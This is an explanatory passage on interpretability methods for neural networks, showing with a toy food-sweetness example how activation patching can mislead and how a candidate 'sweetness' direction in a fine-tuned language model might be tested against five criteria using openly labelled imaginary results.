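An intervention can change a network's output without showing much about how the network normally works. This can happen when the intervention creates an activation outside the network's normal range. If sweetness runs from 0 to 10 and an analyst adds 20 to cucumber's value, the later layers receive an input unlike anything in training, and their output may not show how the network processes ordinary foods. Barez and colleagues raise this problem for Patchscopes. Patching in values from real foods reduces the risk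 but doesn't remove it, because honey's sweetness and lemon's sourness may never occur together.

A less obvious error occurs when a patch activates a dormant pathway. Suppose a layer has two coordinates besides those the network normally uses. The first, s, equals the food's sweetness, but no later layer uses it. The second, d, would strongly affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every real food. An analyst tests the direction (1, 1), which ranks foods perfectly by sweetness because d never varies.

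| Activation | s | d |
|---|---|---|
| Honey | 9 | 0 |
| Cucumber | 2 | 0 |
| Cucumber after patching along (1, 1) | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Honey and cucumber differ by (7, 0), and the part of this difference along (1, 1) is (3.5, 3.5). Adding that part to cucumber's activation raises d to 3.5, which changes the output. The direction passes both tests, since it tracks sweetness and patching it affects the decision, but the network normally uses neither coordinate.

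Testing the two parts separately exposes the error. Patching only s has no effect because no later computation uses it, and patching only d has no effect because d is 0 for both foods. The analyst can also compare the patched activation with ordinary ones and notice that no food has a d of 3.5. Finding such a split is harder in a real network because nobody knows the two coordinates in advance.

### Testing a direction for sweetness

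Barez and colleagues propose judging claims about a network's internals on five criteria: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. One such claim could be that a language model uses a certain direction as its measure of sweetness when picking the sweeter of two foods.

The direction could come from the phrase "a very sweet food", as in ProtoSim. Kumar and colleagues found that this direction ranks foods little better than chance before fine-tuning, so the claim would already fail for the unmodified model. Its success after fine-tuning is good evidence that the fine-tuned model's vectors encode information about sweetness, but a ranking test can't show whether the model uses the direction to answer questions.

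The next table gives made-up results for the remaining tests on such a fine-tuned model. The model answers 90% of the questions correctly, and guessing would give 50%. M is accuracy minus 50 percentage points, because if M were raw accuracy, a model reduced to guessing would still have a sufficiency of 0.56.

| Dimension | Test | Imaginary result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Correlation between the gap that the direction shows for a pair and the measured effect of removing the direction | 0.70 |
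| Completeness | Share of pairs for which removing it shifts the answer's probability by at least 0.1 | 55% |
| Stability | Average cosine similarity between directions from ten wordings of the phrase | 0.85 |
| Causal validity: necessity | Accuracy falls from 90% to 74% without the direction | 1 − 24/40 = 0.40 |
| Causal validity: sufficiency | Accuracy is 62% with only the direction intact | 12/40 = 0.30 |
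| Causal validity: specificity | Removal costs 16 points on sweetness, 12 on yellowness and 4 on sourness | 16/32 = 0.50 |
| Human interpretability | People predict the model's answers correctly 81% of the time with the direction's scores, 76% without | +5 points |

Removing random directions should serve as a control. If that lowers accuracy by only one point, the 16-point fall is good evidence that the model uses something along this direction. The high stability means that the result doesn't depend on one particular phrase.

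But half of the total effect is on other qualities, mostly yellowness. The direction may have the same fault as one based on banana alone, and stability can't rule this out because all ten wordings may share the fault. The analyst could look for a direction that ranks foods equally well within each colour and repeat the tests. Completeness and sufficiency are also low, so the model must rely on other information for many pairs.

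Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for success are partly arbitrary and that running every test takes considerable resources. But the original claim would fail any reasonable threshold on these numbers. The analyst could say that the direction contributes to the model's comparisons of sweetness and also affects its judgements of colour, but not that it is the model's measure of sweetness.
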